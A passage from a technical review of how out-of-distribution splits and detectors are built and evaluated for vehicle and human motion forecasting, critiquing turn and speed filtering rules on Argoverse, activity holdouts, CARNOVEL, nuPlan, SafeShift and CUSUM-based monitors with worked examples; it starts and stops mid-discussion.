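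These results are more stable across repeated runs than those on Argoverse, but they test something different. The training data lack collisions rather than a type of manoeuvre, and a policy that is about to crash may already be driving oddly. De Vita and colleagues also don't specify when they scored the safe drives. If they did so during quieter parts of the drive, some of the separation could reflect whether the car was in the middle of an intersection or had already left it.

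### The turn rule also measures speed

For the Argoverse splits, De Vita and colleagues say they follow the taxonomy of Schmidt and colleagues, but they use only its categories. Schmidt and colleagues identify turns from the map. Their method matches each position to lanes whose centrelines are within 2.5 metres, searches for a connected sequence of lanes that fits the whole trajectory, and uses those lanes' turn direction as the label. They analyse speed separately, and it does not affect the turn label.

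De Vita and colleagues instead compute turns from the positions alone. For each pair of successive steps, (Δx₁, Δy₁) and (Δx₂, Δy₂), they calculate the cross product

Δx₁Δy₂ − Δy₁Δx₂.

The cross product is positive when the path bends left, negative when it bends right and zero when it is straight. A trajectory's turn sum is the sum of the cross products along it, and is compared with a threshold of 1 in either direction.

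The difficulty is that a cross product equals the two step lengths multiplied together, times the sine of the angle between the steps. Argoverse has ten positions per second, so a car at v metres per second moves 0.1v metres per step. For small angles the sine is almost equal to the angle in radians. At constant speed, the turn sum is therefore approximately

(0.1v)² × total heading change in radians.

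Doubling the speed quadruples the sum for the same turn. Three left-hand paths show the effect.

| Path | Speed | Heading change | Turn sum | Reaches 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn at a junction | 10 m/s | 90° | 1.0² × 1.57 = 1.57 | Yes |
| The same turn, slower | 5 m/s | 90° | 0.5² × 1.57 = 0.39 | No |
| Bend in a fast road | 15 m/s | 30° | 1.5² × 0.52 = 1.18 | Yes |

The slow car makes a full turn at a junction but stays below the threshold, while the fast car follows a bend and exceeds it. A car must take a 90-degree turn at about 8 m/s (29 km/h) to reach a turn sum of 1. That is fast for a street corner, since on a curve with a radius of 10 metres it would mean a sideways acceleration of 6.4 m/s², roughly two thirds of gravity. A driver who accepts 3 m/s² would take that corner at about 5.5 m/s and have a turn sum of only 0.47. On a 25-metre curve, the same driver could go faster and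 would reach 1.18.

This affects left and right turns unequally. Argoverse comes from American cities, where cars drive on the right, so right turns stay close to the kerb while left turns take a wider path across the junction. The rule should therefore miss a larger share of right turns than left turns. It picks out fast turning, including on bends where nobody would say that the car had turned.

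Dividing each cross product by the two step lengths before adding would remove most of the problem. The three sums would then be about 1.57, 1.57 and 0.52, and a threshold of 1 would separate both junction turns from the bend. Cars that are barely moving would need a minimum step length, because small position errors can make a very short step point in any direction. The map-based method would also separate the three paths correctly if the map marks the junction lanes as turns and the bend as an ordinary lane.

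De Vita and colleagues attribute the one-point gap between their right-turn and left-turn results to a skew in the turn sums, and describe Argoverse as skewed towards right turns. Schmidt and colleagues found more left turns than right. The two findings may be compatible, because positive sums are left turns and a histogram with a long right-hand tail would show many strong left turns. A one-point gap hardly needs an explanation, given how much De Vita and colleagues report that repeated runs vary.

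### Whether straight driving stays in training

Another problem is that the printed rule removes straight trajectories. De Vita and colleagues write that they remove trajectories with a turn sum below 1 in the experiment "turn_right", and those with a sum above −1 in a second experiment, also called "turn_right" but presumably meant for left turns. A straight trajectory has a sum near 0, so it is removed in both. To remove only right turns in the first experiment and only left turns in the second, the two thresholds would have to be swapped.

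| Experiment | Training data left by the printed rule | Training data left if the thresholds change places |
|---|---|---|
| Right turns | Only left bends with a sum of at least 1 | Everything except right bends below −1 |
| Left turns | Only right bends with a sum of at most −1 | Everything except left bends above 1 |

De Vita and colleagues say they aim to remove specific manoeuvres, which fits the last column. A mistake in the printed rule is also plausible, since the paper gives two experiments the same name and names one learning algorithm for the simulator in its abstract and another in its main text. But they also say they chose the thresholds so that the model learns "a strong directional bias", and they suspect that training failed to converge because they had removed too many trajectories. Both statements fit the printed rule better.

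Exchanging the thresholds in the printed right-turn rule would greatly change how much training data remains. Schmidt and colleagues found that Argoverse consists almost exclusively of straight driving, and *Action Sequence Predictions of Vehicles in Urban Environments* (2020) likewise reports that most of the behaviour in it is cruising. If, for illustration, 5% of the 205,942 training trajectories had a turn sum of at least 1, the printed rule would leave about 10,300. If 5% were right bends, the rule with exchanged thresholds would leave about 195,600.

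The printed rule would also change what the detector has to recognise, because most OOD cases in the right-turn experiment would be cars driving straight ahead and few would be right turns. An AUROC of 71.3% would then mainly measure how well the detector separates straight driving from fast left bends. Speed alone would help the detector tell them apart, because a car must move fairly fast to reach a sum of 1, so almost every slow vehicle would be OOD.

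The paper links to released code. Anyone rebuilding these splits should check the inequality there and count the trajectories left after filtering, since the count alone would show which rule was used.

### Smaller gradients on the removed cases

On Argoverse, De Vita and colleagues found that OOD cases often had smaller gradients than ID cases. The detector is supposed to give unfamiliar cases larger gradients, as it does on Shifts. They attribute the Argoverse result to training that did not converge.

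That explanation is possible, but a small training set need not have this effect. Zhou and colleagues trained HiVT on as little as 5% of Argoverse to study how much data it needs, and could still compare its errors with those of the other models. Their subsets presumably kept the normal mix of behaviour, whereas the turn rule as printed would leave only fast bends.

The smaller gradients on OOD cases may have a simpler cause. If the rule was applied as printed, the ID cases are bends and most OOD cases are straight, which makes the OOD cases easier to forecast. A decoder could then make smaller errors on them, and so produce smaller gradients, even if nothing went wrong in training. Another possible cause, as in the loss example above, is that the decoder widens its spread on unfamiliar cases. The cause could differ between the three splits, and the paper's plot of the gradients doesn't identify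 the split it shows.

The reversal also makes the results table harder to interpret. If higher scores are supposed to mean OOD, a score that is usually lower for OOD cases has an AUROC below 50%, yet all three reported values are above 70%. De Vita and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy. They may have reversed the score for Argoverse, or the plotted gradients may come from a different run or split than the results in the table. If they did reverse the score, the detector as they define it would have an AUROC of 28.7% on right turns instead of 71.3%.

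An engineer could not know to reverse the score without seeing the OOD cases, as with CoverNet's confidence on the nuScenes speed split. An engineer relying on the results from Shifts and the simulator would treat large gradients as a sign that a case is OOD, which could make the detector worse than chance on these Argoverse splits.

### Turns that come later and turns by other cars

The turn sum covers the future as well as the observed past. An Argoverse trajectory has 50 positions, which give 48 cross products because each one needs three positions. Only 18 of them use just the 20 observed positions. The car in the first worked example has a sum of 1.57. If it turns evenly throughout the five seconds, the sum has reached only 0.59 when the detector must give its score.

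Some cars may not have begun to turn by the end of the observed past. If 57% of the right-turn cases were indistinguishable from ID cases up to that point, the highest possible AUROC with the thresholds exchanged would be 71.3%. The real share is unknown, so the result could be close to the best possible or well short of it. Computing the turn sum separately for the first two seconds would show how many of the turns had begun. Schmidt and colleagues' map-based labels wouldn't solve this, because they also depend on the whole trajectory.

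Neighbouring agents that turn probably stay in the training data too. De Vita and colleagues describe filtering trajectories but mention no filter for the other agents in a scene. Zhou and colleagues average HiVT's training loss over all agents, so the model also learns to predict the neighbours' right turns.

Many right turns by neighbouring agents could remain in the training data. Zhou and colleagues put the average number of agents per scene at close to 32. If 180,000 scenes remain after the focal agents' right turns are removed, and one in every 100 of the 31 neighbours turns right, the model would still train on about 56,000 right turns. It may learn less from these than from the focal agents' turns, because many neighbours have incomplete tracks and some are pedestrians. An easy remedy is to leave turning neighbours out of the loss but keep them in the input, though the model would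 still receive their right turns as context.

### The maximum-speed rule

For the speed split, De Vita and colleagues divide the distance between successive positions by 0.1 seconds and take the largest value as the vehicle's maximum speed. They remove every trajectory whose maximum speed exceeds the median speed observed in the training data.

This rule removes about half of the trajectories if the median is taken over their maximum speeds. If the median is taken over all the individual speed readings, the rule removes at least half and usually more, because a single reading above the median excludes the whole trajectory. Suppose three cars have speeds of 4, 5 and 6 m/s, 5, 8 and 12 m/s, and 11, 12 and 13 m/s. The median of the nine readings is 8 m/s, so the rule keeps only the first car. The median of the three maximum speeds is 12 m/s, so the rule keeps the first two.

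In either case, the fast vehicles in this split are not unusual. They make up at least half of the dataset, and the limit is an ordinary speed for Argoverse.

Taking the maximum makes the label sensitive to tracking errors. Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2022), in *An Empirical Bayes Analysis of Object Trajectory Representation Models*, estimated the error in the recorded positions of vehicles in Argoverse. The error in measured distance from the recording car had a standard deviation of 0.13 metres at 10 metres and 0.25 metres at 40 metres. They estimated a further error of 0.16 metres, which they attribute to unstable timing in the tracking system.

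Together these give a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.29 metres along the line of sight. Speed is calculated by subtracting one position from the next and dividing by 0.1 seconds. If the two position errors are independent, the subtraction multiplies the error by √2, so the error in speed is about 3 to 4 m/s. The largest of 49 such errors will typically be more than twice that, so the maximum speed of a vehicle moving steadily could come out 6 to 9 m/s too high. Tracking software smooths positions over time, which makes neighbouring errors more alike, so the real effect is probably smaller. It should still be worse for distant vehicles, and some of them will count as fast because the recording car's sensors measured their positions poorly.

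The same errors can make straight driving look like a turn. With independent errors of 0.16 metres in each direction, a car driving perfectly straight at 10 m/s for five seconds would have a turn sum with a standard deviation of about 0.64. Roughly 12% of such cars would fall outside the range from −1 to 1. Smoothing should reduce this figure too, but straight driving is so common in Argoverse that even a few per cent of it could make up a substantial part of the supposed turns.

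Timing also causes mistakes, because the 0.1-second interval between positions is only nominal. Yao and colleagues found that the 50 positions of an Argoverse trajectory could span from 4.81 to 25.64 seconds, and they discarded 22.81% of the trajectories because of their timing. If positions are actually 0.2 seconds apart, the speed calculated by the speed rule is twice the true speed, and the turn sum calculated by the turn rule is four times what it should be. The turn sum of the car that turned at 5 m/s in the worked example would rise from 0.39 to 1.57, and the car would be removed as a turn. Argoverse supplies timestamps that give the actual intervals. Measuring speed over a whole second would also reduce the effect of independent position errors to a tenth.

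The maximum speed, like the turn sum, can depend on motion after the detector has given its score. A car waiting at a red light may count as fast because it reaches 12 m/s three seconds later. This makes the split harder than the nuScenes speed split, where the observed past is enough to apply the rule. It may partly explain the gap between 79.2% on this split and ISAP's 95.5% on the nuScenes one, although the datasets, detectors and thresholds also differ.

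The highest speed in the observed two seconds would have been an informative baseline. No ID vehicle exceeds the limit, so every removed vehicle that exceeds it in those two seconds would rank above all the ID vehicles. Even if 40% of the removed vehicles exceeded the limit only later and had the same observed speeds as the ID group, this baseline would reach an AUROC of 80%, slightly above the gradient score. Computing it on the Argoverse validation set would take a few minutes.

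## Leaving out activities, road scenes and risky situations

A turn rule or a speed rule uses one physical quantity calculated for each vehicle. Researchers have also held out named categories, such as an activity or a type of road, and scenes that rank high on a score combining many measurements. The choice affects what the OOD cases have in common, and so how to interpret a failure on them.

### Training on walking and testing on other activities

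Bourached, Griffiths and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Model-Enhanced Human Motion Prediction*, left activities out of the training data to test a model of human body motion. The model predicts the pose of a whole body, as a set of joint angles, instead of a position on a road. In the Human3.6M dataset, seven actors perform 15 actions, including walking, eating and sitting down. Bourached and colleagues trained the model on walking alone and tested it on all 15 actions, performed by an actor whose recordings they had kept out of training. With a second dataset, from Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), they trained it on basketball and tested it on basketball and seven other actions.

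This split keeps only one pattern, walking, whereas most constructed splits remove one pattern and keep the rest. The training set is also deliberately small, which may contribute to the errors. A strength of the procedure is that the models were tuned only on walking errors, so the held-out actions did not influence the settings.

They also checked that the actions differ in the model's input by training a simple classifier to identify the action from ten frames of motion (0.4 seconds). Of the cases it labelled as walking, 91% were correct, and it found 83% of all walking cases. It labelled half of the walking cases it missed as "walking together", a separate action in the dataset. On the CMU data, it identified basketball without any mistakes. A check like this takes little effort and shows roughly how many OOD cases a detector could recognise at best.

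The table gives errors in joint angles 0.4 seconds ahead for the standard network that they tested.

| Training action | Tested action | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Walking | 0.65 |
| Walking | Walking together | 0.72 |
| Walking | Eating | 0.79 |
| Walking | Sitting down | 1.69 |
| Basketball | Basketball | 1.25 |
| Basketball | Walking | 1.18 |
| Basketball | Jumping | 1.98 |

The network trained on basketball predicted walking slightly better than it predicted basketball, even though the classifier never confused the two. So an action can be easy to distinguish from the training action and still be easy to predict. The high error on sitting down is harder to interpret, because the results don't include a network trained on all the actions for comparison.

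Bourached and colleagues then added a variational autoencoder to the network as a second branch. The reported average error on the 14 held-out actions fell from 1.27 to 1.21. The error fell from 1.69 to 1.33 on sitting down but stayed at 1.61 on phoning. Sitting down alone accounts for about two fifths of the average gain, so the result depends a good deal on which actions the dataset contains.

They suggest that the new branch could also help to detect anomalies, but they tested only prediction. When they trained the network on all actions and gave the classifier the branch's latent variables instead of the raw motion, it classified actions no better than chance. So a detector that used only those variables would probably struggle to tell walking from sitting down.

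### Driving on unfamiliar kinds of road

In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) evaluate driving rather than forecasting. Their benchmark, CARNOVEL, runs in the CARLA driving simulator. An agent learns by imitating the simulator's autopilot in one town, Town01, and must then reach destinations elsewhere. Seven tasks involve turns at unusual angles, four involve hills, five involve roundabouts and 11 take place in a busy town. Each agent attempts every task ten times, for a total of 270 trials. A trial succeeds if the agent arrives without an accident or a traffic violation.

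Their own method, robust imitative planning (RIP), uses an ensemble of models. Each model gives a candidate plan a log-likelihood, which is higher the more the plan resembles what the autopilot would do. The variance of these values across the ensemble is the OOD score. RIP chooses either the plan with the highest average log-likelihood or the one with the highest minimum. In this made-up example, the two rules choose different plans.

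| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Minimum | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut across the roundabout | −1 | −1 | −9 | −3.7 | −9 | 14.2 |
| Follow the curve | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0 |

Model 1 alone would cut across the roundabout, and so would a planner that averages the models' scores. A planner that uses the minimum score follows the curve, because one model gives cutting across a very low score.

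The next table shows success rates for both versions of RIP and two earlier methods. The deep imitative model is a single model of the same kind as those in RIP's ensemble. The version of learning by cheating shown here receives the simulator's true state instead of camera images.

| Method | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by cheating, true state | 2.9% | 5.0% | 0% | 65.5% |
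| Deep imitative model | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% | 47.1% |
| RIP, average | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% | 64.5% |
| RIP, minimum | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% | 62.7% |

On roundabouts, both versions of RIP did about twice as well as the single model. The gap between the two versions, 38% and 42%, is only two trials out of 50, so it is weak evidence that either is better.

As in the nuScenes roundabout split, the place changes along with the type of road. But a new town alone is unlikely to explain the failures, because Filos and colleagues report that the deep imitative model and the camera version of learning by cheating succeed almost every time on the ordinary CARLA test, where they train in Town01 and drive in Town02. They also write that both methods score almost 0% on roundabouts, though their results table gives 20% and 8%. The agent with the true state failed on every roundabout, so unfamiliar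 camera images cannot be the whole explanation.

A simulator test shows how a failure affects the drive, which an error in metres does not, but the cause of the failure is harder to trace. The agent may misjudge the road, choose a bad plan or make a small steering error that carries it somewhere the autopilot never went. To see whether missing examples were part of the cause, Filos and colleagues let the agent request demonstrations from the autopilot when its OOD score was high, and learn from them. Success on the hardest tasks rose with the number of demonstrations, which suggests that missing examples were part of the cause.

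Unlike the tests on nuScenes and Argoverse, this detection test measures whether an OOD score predicts a crash. It uses 50 scenes per method that ended in a crash, with the score recorded four seconds earlier. RIP's variance gave a useful warning, but the single model's likelihood did not. If an agent drives safely through a roundabout with a high score, this test counts a false alarm, although the same score would be correct in a test of whether the detector recognises roundabouts.

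### Holding out the rarer scenario types in nuPlan

*REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) holds out many categories at once. It uses nuPlan, a dataset for motion planning, in which a model chooses the path of its own vehicle. The scenes in nuPlan are labelled with 73 scenario types. Wang and colleagues rank these types by frequency and treat the more common half, which makes up 95% of the data, as ID and the rest as OOD. They train four planners on 300,000 ID scenarios and evaluate them on 19,685 scenarios, both ID and OOD, with at most 500 from each type.

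The rule removes only 5% of the data, so the smaller training set is unlikely to explain the results, as it could when a speed limit at the median removes half the data. But the frequency of a label is a poor measure of how unusual the motion is. One OOD type is driving through a pickup and drop-off area without stopping, which may look much like driving along any other road. Frequency also depends on where the recording cars went. If they had spent more time at airports, this type might have been common enough to count as ID.

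Their detector estimates how common a scene's encoding is among the ID training scenes. It works on the planner's latent space by flow matching.

1. Draw a starting point z₀ from a simple distribution, here a mixture of Gaussians, and take a training scene's encoding z₁ as the end point.
2. Choose a point on the path between them and train a network to predict the velocity there. After many such pairs, the network describes a flow that carries the simple distribution to the distribution of ID encodings.
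3. For a test scene, follow the flow backwards from its encoding to a starting point.
4. Calculate the log-likelihood of that starting point, and subtract the amount by which the flow spreads points out along the way:

log p₁(z₁) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ ∇·u_t(z_t) dt.

Here u_t is the velocity at time t, and its divergence ∇·u_t measures the spreading. Suppose a one-dimensional flow doubles every distance from zero, so the integral is ln 2, or 0.69. An encoding at 2 came from a starting point at 1, which has a log-likelihood of −1.42 under a standard Gaussian. Subtracting 0.69 gives the encoding a score of −2.11. An encoding at 6 came from 3 and scores −6.11, so it is more likely to be OOD. Wang and colleagues combine this score with a measure of the planner's confidence in its candidate paths.

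The table gives averages over the four planners. The last column is the share of OOD scenes that the detector misses when its threshold accepts 95% of ID scenes.

| Test mode | AUROC, best other detector | AUROC, REDOUBT | OOD scenes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drive | 75.7% | 85.2% | 55.1% |
| Simulation, other agents do not react | 75.5% | 83.0% | 59.7% |
| Simulation, other agents react | 75.7% | 82.1% | 61.5% |

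The detector clearly outperforms the alternatives but still misses more than half of the OOD scenes at this threshold. If it monitored 1,000 scenes in nuPlan's natural proportions (950 ID and 50 OOD), it would raise about 48 false alarms and 22 correct ones on recorded drives. Some of the missed scenes may belong to rare types that contain ordinary driving, in which case the problem is more with the OOD label than with the detector.

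Wang and colleagues also combine the detector with a module that predicts collisions and departures from the drivable area, and together they flag 90.5% of potentially unsafe scenes. That figure counts every OOD scene as unsafe, even if the planner drives it without a violation. The paper reports no false-alarm rate, which matters because a system that flagged every scene would score 100%. It also doesn't report violation rates separately for common and rare types, so the split does not directly measure how much worse the planners drive on the types missing from their training data.

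### Holding out risky scenes

*SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) uses a risk score to choose which scenes to hold out from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Collisions are rare in recorded traffic, so the score also has to cover scenes in which somebody avoided one.

1. For each agent, they measure features of its own motion, such as speed, acceleration and how unusual its path is. For each pair of agents, they measure signs of conflict, such as the time to collision. They invert features like this one so that a larger number always means more risk.
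2. They take the highest value of each feature over the scene, multiply it by a fixed weight and add the results. An agent's score is the sum for its own motion plus the sums for all the pairs it belongs to.
3. They repeat the calculation with a what-if path, in which the agent continues along its lane at constant speed after the observed past while the others move as recorded. They keep the higher of the agent's two scores.
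4. They combine the agents' scores into one for the scene, with more weight on agents close to those that the model must predict, and adjust for the number of agents.

Suppose a driver brakes for a cyclist and the time to collision never falls below four seconds. The inverted feature is then 1/4. If the car had continued at the same speed, the time might have fallen to half a second, giving a value of 2, so the what-if path shows a risk that can't be seen in the recorded path.

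The top 20% of scenes, about 35,000, form the OOD test set, and about 135,000 remain for training and validation. Stoler and colleagues also made a random split of the same size, which helps to separate the effect of removing risky scenes from that of having less data. The table shows their results for MTR, a strong forecasting model at the time. The collision rate is the average number of other agents' recorded paths that a predicted path runs into.

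| Split | Scenes | ADE | FDE | Collision rate, MTR | Collision rate, recorded paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Validation | 0.73 m | 1.58 m | 0.062 | 0.008 |
| Random | Test | 0.73 m | 1.59 m | 0.061 | 0.009 |
| Risk score | Validation (ID) | 0.72 m | 1.59 m | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| Risk score | Test (OOD) | 0.74 m | 1.59 m | 0.100 | 0.017 |

MTR's collision rate more than doubles on the risky scenes, but its distance errors barely change. This is probably because road users are closer together in these scenes, so an error of the same size more often makes a predicted path overlap another road user's. The recorded paths also overlap more often in these scenes. The higher collision rate matters for planning, but it does not show that the motion was new to the model.

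Comparison with the random split suggests that removing the risky scenes did MTR little harm. Weighting its collision rates by the share of ID and OOD scenes gives 0.8 × 0.044 + 0.2 × 0.100, or about 0.055, compared with about 0.061 for the model trained on a random mixture. This comparison is rough because the published rates are averages over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. The results for A-VRNN, a weaker model, are less reassuring. Its ADE was about 1.8 metres with the random split, compared with 1.99 metres on ID scenes and 2.13 on OOD scenes with the risk split. Running the randomly trained models on only the high-scoring scenes in their test set would give a clearer comparison without new training.

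The collision rate is also closely connected to the score. Time to collision and actual overlaps both raise a scene's score, so high-scoring scenes should produce more collisions for almost any forecasting model. Stoler and colleagues treat a larger rise in collisions as evidence of a better split, so they prefer the formula described above. The next table compares that formula with two simpler versions.

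| Paths used for the score | FDE, ID scenes | FDE, OOD scenes | Rise in MTR's collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded paths only | 1.57 m | 1.64 m | 115% |
| What-if paths for all agents | 1.61 m | 1.55 m | 111% |
| Full formula | 1.59 m | 1.59 m | 127% |

Depending on the formula, forecasting errors in metres are slightly higher, slightly lower or the same on the OOD scenes. All three versions select scenes with more collisions, so that result is more reliable. The full formula is preferred over the others because of fairly small differences, and there are no repeated training runs to show how much the rates vary.

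### Named categories compared with scores

A failure on a named category is easier to act on than a failure on the scenes with the top 20% of risk scores. If an agent fails at roundabouts, an engineer can collect recordings of roundabouts or keep the vehicle away from them. But one scene may have a high risk score because a car is driving fast on an empty road, and another because pedestrians are crossing between slow cars. Publishing the features that contributed most to each scene's score would help separate such cases.

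A category can mix easy and hard cases under one label. Bourached and colleagues acknowledge that human movements can vary a lot within one action and hardly differ between two. Walking together and sitting down are both OOD in their test, but the network trained on walking predicts walking together almost as well as walking and fails badly on sitting down. Category labels also don't show how far each case lies from the training data.

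A score ranks all the cases, so a researcher can move the threshold, leave a gap around it, or plot the error against the score to see whether performance declines gradually. Stoler and colleagues used a single threshold, so their results do not show where the rise in collisions begins.

The ranking depends on the weights, and even on the units. If speed enters the sum in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second and its weight stays the same, it counts 3.6 times as much. Scenes with fast cars then move up the ranking, and some scenes with close interactions drop below the threshold. Two groups could both hold out the "riskiest" 20% of the same dataset and test on quite different scenes.

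### Behaviour that is absent and behaviour that is rare

The nuPlan split removes rare scenario types from training entirely. Results on the split therefore measure how a planner handles types missing from its training data. A planner trained on all of nuPlan would have some examples of these types and might handle them better.

Giving rare cases more weight in training can help a model learn them, but only if the data contains some. Suppose 300 of 300,000 training cases show a car reversing. If each counts 50 times in the training loss, together they have the weight of 15,000 ordinary cases, and the model may learn to predict reversing. If the researcher has removed all 300, the model can only extrapolate from related behaviour, and a detector has to recognise reversing without any examples of it.

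*Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (Rao, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) deals with rare cases that stay in training. Its model, SAML, calculates a tail index, a number meant to be higher for rarer and more demanding situations. The inputs include changes in speed, the curvature of the path, the inverse time to collision and the density of surrounding agents, and many of them resemble the features in the SafeShift score. The index guides a memory of typical motion patterns, which is meant to stop common behaviour from dominating the forecast. SAML does not use the index to divide the data.

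Rao and colleagues object to two common ways of finding rare cases. Clusters of similar trajectories are hard to interpret and depend on the clustering settings, and labels based on a model's errors reflect that model's weaknesses. The tail index avoids both problems, but an index built from abrupt motion and close interactions will miss behaviour that is rare and calm, such as a car reversing slowly on an empty street.

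The nuScenes evaluation of SAML scores each model on the 1% to 5% of test cases where that model makes its largest errors, so it does not test the tail index directly. With five guesses per case, SAML has a minADE of 6.21 metres on its worst 1%, compared with 7.50 metres for the next best model on its own worst 1%. This is a fair comparison of how bad the worst forecasts get, but each model is scored on different cases, which may be ambiguous rather than rare. Results on the cases with the highest tail index would show whether SAML does better on rare behaviour.

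Their experiment with half of the training data is more informative about rarity. SAML's minADE rose by 10% over all test cases, from 1.18 to 1.30 metres, and by 26% on the worst 1%, from 6.21 to 7.81 metres. If the half was a random sample, it contained about half as many examples of each rare behaviour. The larger rise among the worst cases fits the idea that removing examples harms predictions of rare behaviour most, though the worst 1% may not be the same cases in the two training runs.

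Stoler and colleagues tried a similar remedy on cases that were absent from the training data. They gave more weight to the riskier agents in the remaining 80% of scenes and supplied the risk score to the model as an input. For MTR, this alone did not help, as the collision rate on the held-out scenes went from 0.100 to 0.103. Adding a training objective that penalises predicted collisions lowered the rate to 0.086, but the ADE rose from 0.74 to 0.89 metres. Training on moderately risky scenes was evidently not enough to prepare the model for the riskiest ones.

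A model can also recognise a rare situation and still predict it incorrectly. In one scene shown by Rao and colleagues, a car unexpectedly reverses on a two-way road, but SAML predicts that it will drive forward. In another, a car stands at an angle as if about to back into a parking space. SAML predicts that it will reverse, but the driver moves forward a little to adjust the car's position.

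## Adding abnormal motion instead of removing normal motion

Researchers can hold out a behaviour pattern only if the data contain it. Pedestrians hardly ever run straight at a moving car, so driving data contain almost no examples of this to remove. Researchers can instead train on all the data and create unfamiliar cases by altering recorded motion. The training set then doesn't shrink, and one trained model can be used for every test. Each altered case can also be compared with its original on the same road, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether turns are harder to predict than straight driving.

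### Small changes that raise the error

Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) built such cases in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*. They took 2,500 scenes from each of three datasets, ApolloScape (dense city traffic in Beijing), NGSIM (two American highways) and nuScenes, and slightly altered the observed past motion of one road user in each scene. The technique comes from work on attacks against forecasting models, in which researchers look for small, physically plausible changes that make a forecast much worse. Guo and colleagues call these cases deceptive because a human observer would see nothing odd in the motion.

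*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) sets explicit limits on the changes. No position moves by more than a metre, and speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within three standard deviations of their training averages. The average displacement is about half a metre. Both papers use the forecasting models GRIP++ and FQA, which each predict a single future. The table gives the ADE of GRIP++ before and after the change.

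| Dataset | 2024 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| ApolloScape | 1.68 → 4.15 m | 1.48 → 3.74 m |
| NGSIM | 4.35 → 7.89 m | 0.73 → 1.82 m |
| nuScenes | 5.82 → 8.16 m | 1.12 → 2.71 m |

The ADE rises in every row, but the size of the rise is uncertain. In the 2024 paper, Guo and colleagues give an average rise of 148.8% over both models, but the rows of their table average about 93%. They also list a root mean squared error of 1.23 metres and an ADE of 4.35 for GRIP++ on NGSIM. A root mean square cannot be smaller than the average of the same distances, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or in another unit. The 2026 figures match the stated average rise of 148%. However, the starting error on nuScenes is less than a fifth of the 2024 figure for the same model, and Guo and Su don't explain the difference.

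### Adding up evidence over time

The detector in the 2024 paper monitors the sequence of prediction errors with a cumulative sum (CUSUM), a method developed for quality control in the 1950s.

1. Estimate the distribution f of errors in ordinary driving and the distribution g of errors after a change.
2. For each new error e, calculate the evidence log(g(e)/f(e)). It is positive if the error fits the changed distribution better.
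3. Add the evidence to the running sum, and reset the sum to zero if it falls below zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold b.

Suppose ordinary errors average 1 metre, changed errors average 3 metres, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The evidence from an error of e metres is then 2e − 4. The change comes at step 4, and the threshold is 7.

| Step | Error | Evidence | Running sum |
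|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 m | −2.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.6 m | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 m | −2.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.1 m | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.4 m | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 3.6 m | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| 7 | 2.9 m | 1.8 | 8.0 |

The large error at step 2 causes no alarm, because the next error cancels it. After the change, the sum keeps growing and passes the threshold three steps later.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. If the errors are independent of each other, a threshold of b gives at most one false alarm every e^b steps on average, where e is the base of natural logarithms. For b = 7, that is about 1,100 steps, or nine minutes at two forecasts a second. The delay is roughly b divided by the average evidence per step after the change. In the example, that average is 2, so the expected delay is about 3.5 steps.

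Errors in real driving are not independent, because successive forecasts cover overlapping stretches of the same motion. Guo and colleagues report an average evidence of 1.98 for GRIP++ on ApolloScape, which again implies a delay of about 3.5 steps at a threshold of 7. In the run they illustrate, however, the change comes at step 490 and the alarm at step 504, 14 steps later. A shorter workshop version with the same title, by Guo, Banerjee and Su, reports the alarm at step 507 in what appears to be the same experiment. For FQA, the 2024 paper gives the average evidence as 0.20 in one table and 1.01 in another, which would mean a delay of 35 or 7 steps.

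Over 10,000 trials on ApolloScape, the detector's average delay was 3 steps when it was given both error distributions in full and 8 steps when each was approximated by a single bell curve. Two simpler statistical tests took 15 and 50 steps at the same false-alarm rate.

### Separate sums for easy and hard driving

Forecasting errors in ordinary driving fall into a low group and a high group. *Dynamic Aware* (Guo and Su, 2025) found that 60% of GRIP++'s errors on nuScenes were in the low group and 40% in the high group. The ordinary ambiguity of traffic may account for part of the high group, since GRIP++ makes only one prediction. A plain CUSUM can falsely signal a change after a run of high errors.

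The mode-aware CUSUM assigns each error to the group it fits better, measures the evidence against that group alone, and keeps a separate sum and threshold for each group. The table compares it with plain CUSUM and with a latent Gaussian mixture, which flags inputs whose internal features are unlike those of the training data. Average precision presumably counts OOD as the positive class.

| Method | AUROC, GRIP++ | AUROC, FQA | Average precision, GRIP++ | Average precision, FQA |
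|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Gaussian mixture | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Plain CUSUM | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Mode-aware CUSUM | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

An AUROC of 0.93 with an average precision of 0.11 suggests that OOD cases are a small share of the test set. At most thresholds, the great majority of alarms would be false.

CUSUM also has an advantage over the latent mixture because it combines many errors, while the mixture scores one input at a time. This advantage has little to do with the quality of the score. If a score separates ID from OOD cases by one standard deviation, its AUROC is 0.76. The sum of four such independent scores separates them by two standard deviations, which raises the AUROC to 0.92. Comparing CUSUM with a running sum of the mixture's scores would have been fairer.

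The 2026 paper tests the same methods again, with GRIP++ as the forecaster, and adds a new detector called DC-MMD.

| Method | NGSIM | nuScenes | ApolloScape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Gaussian mixture | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
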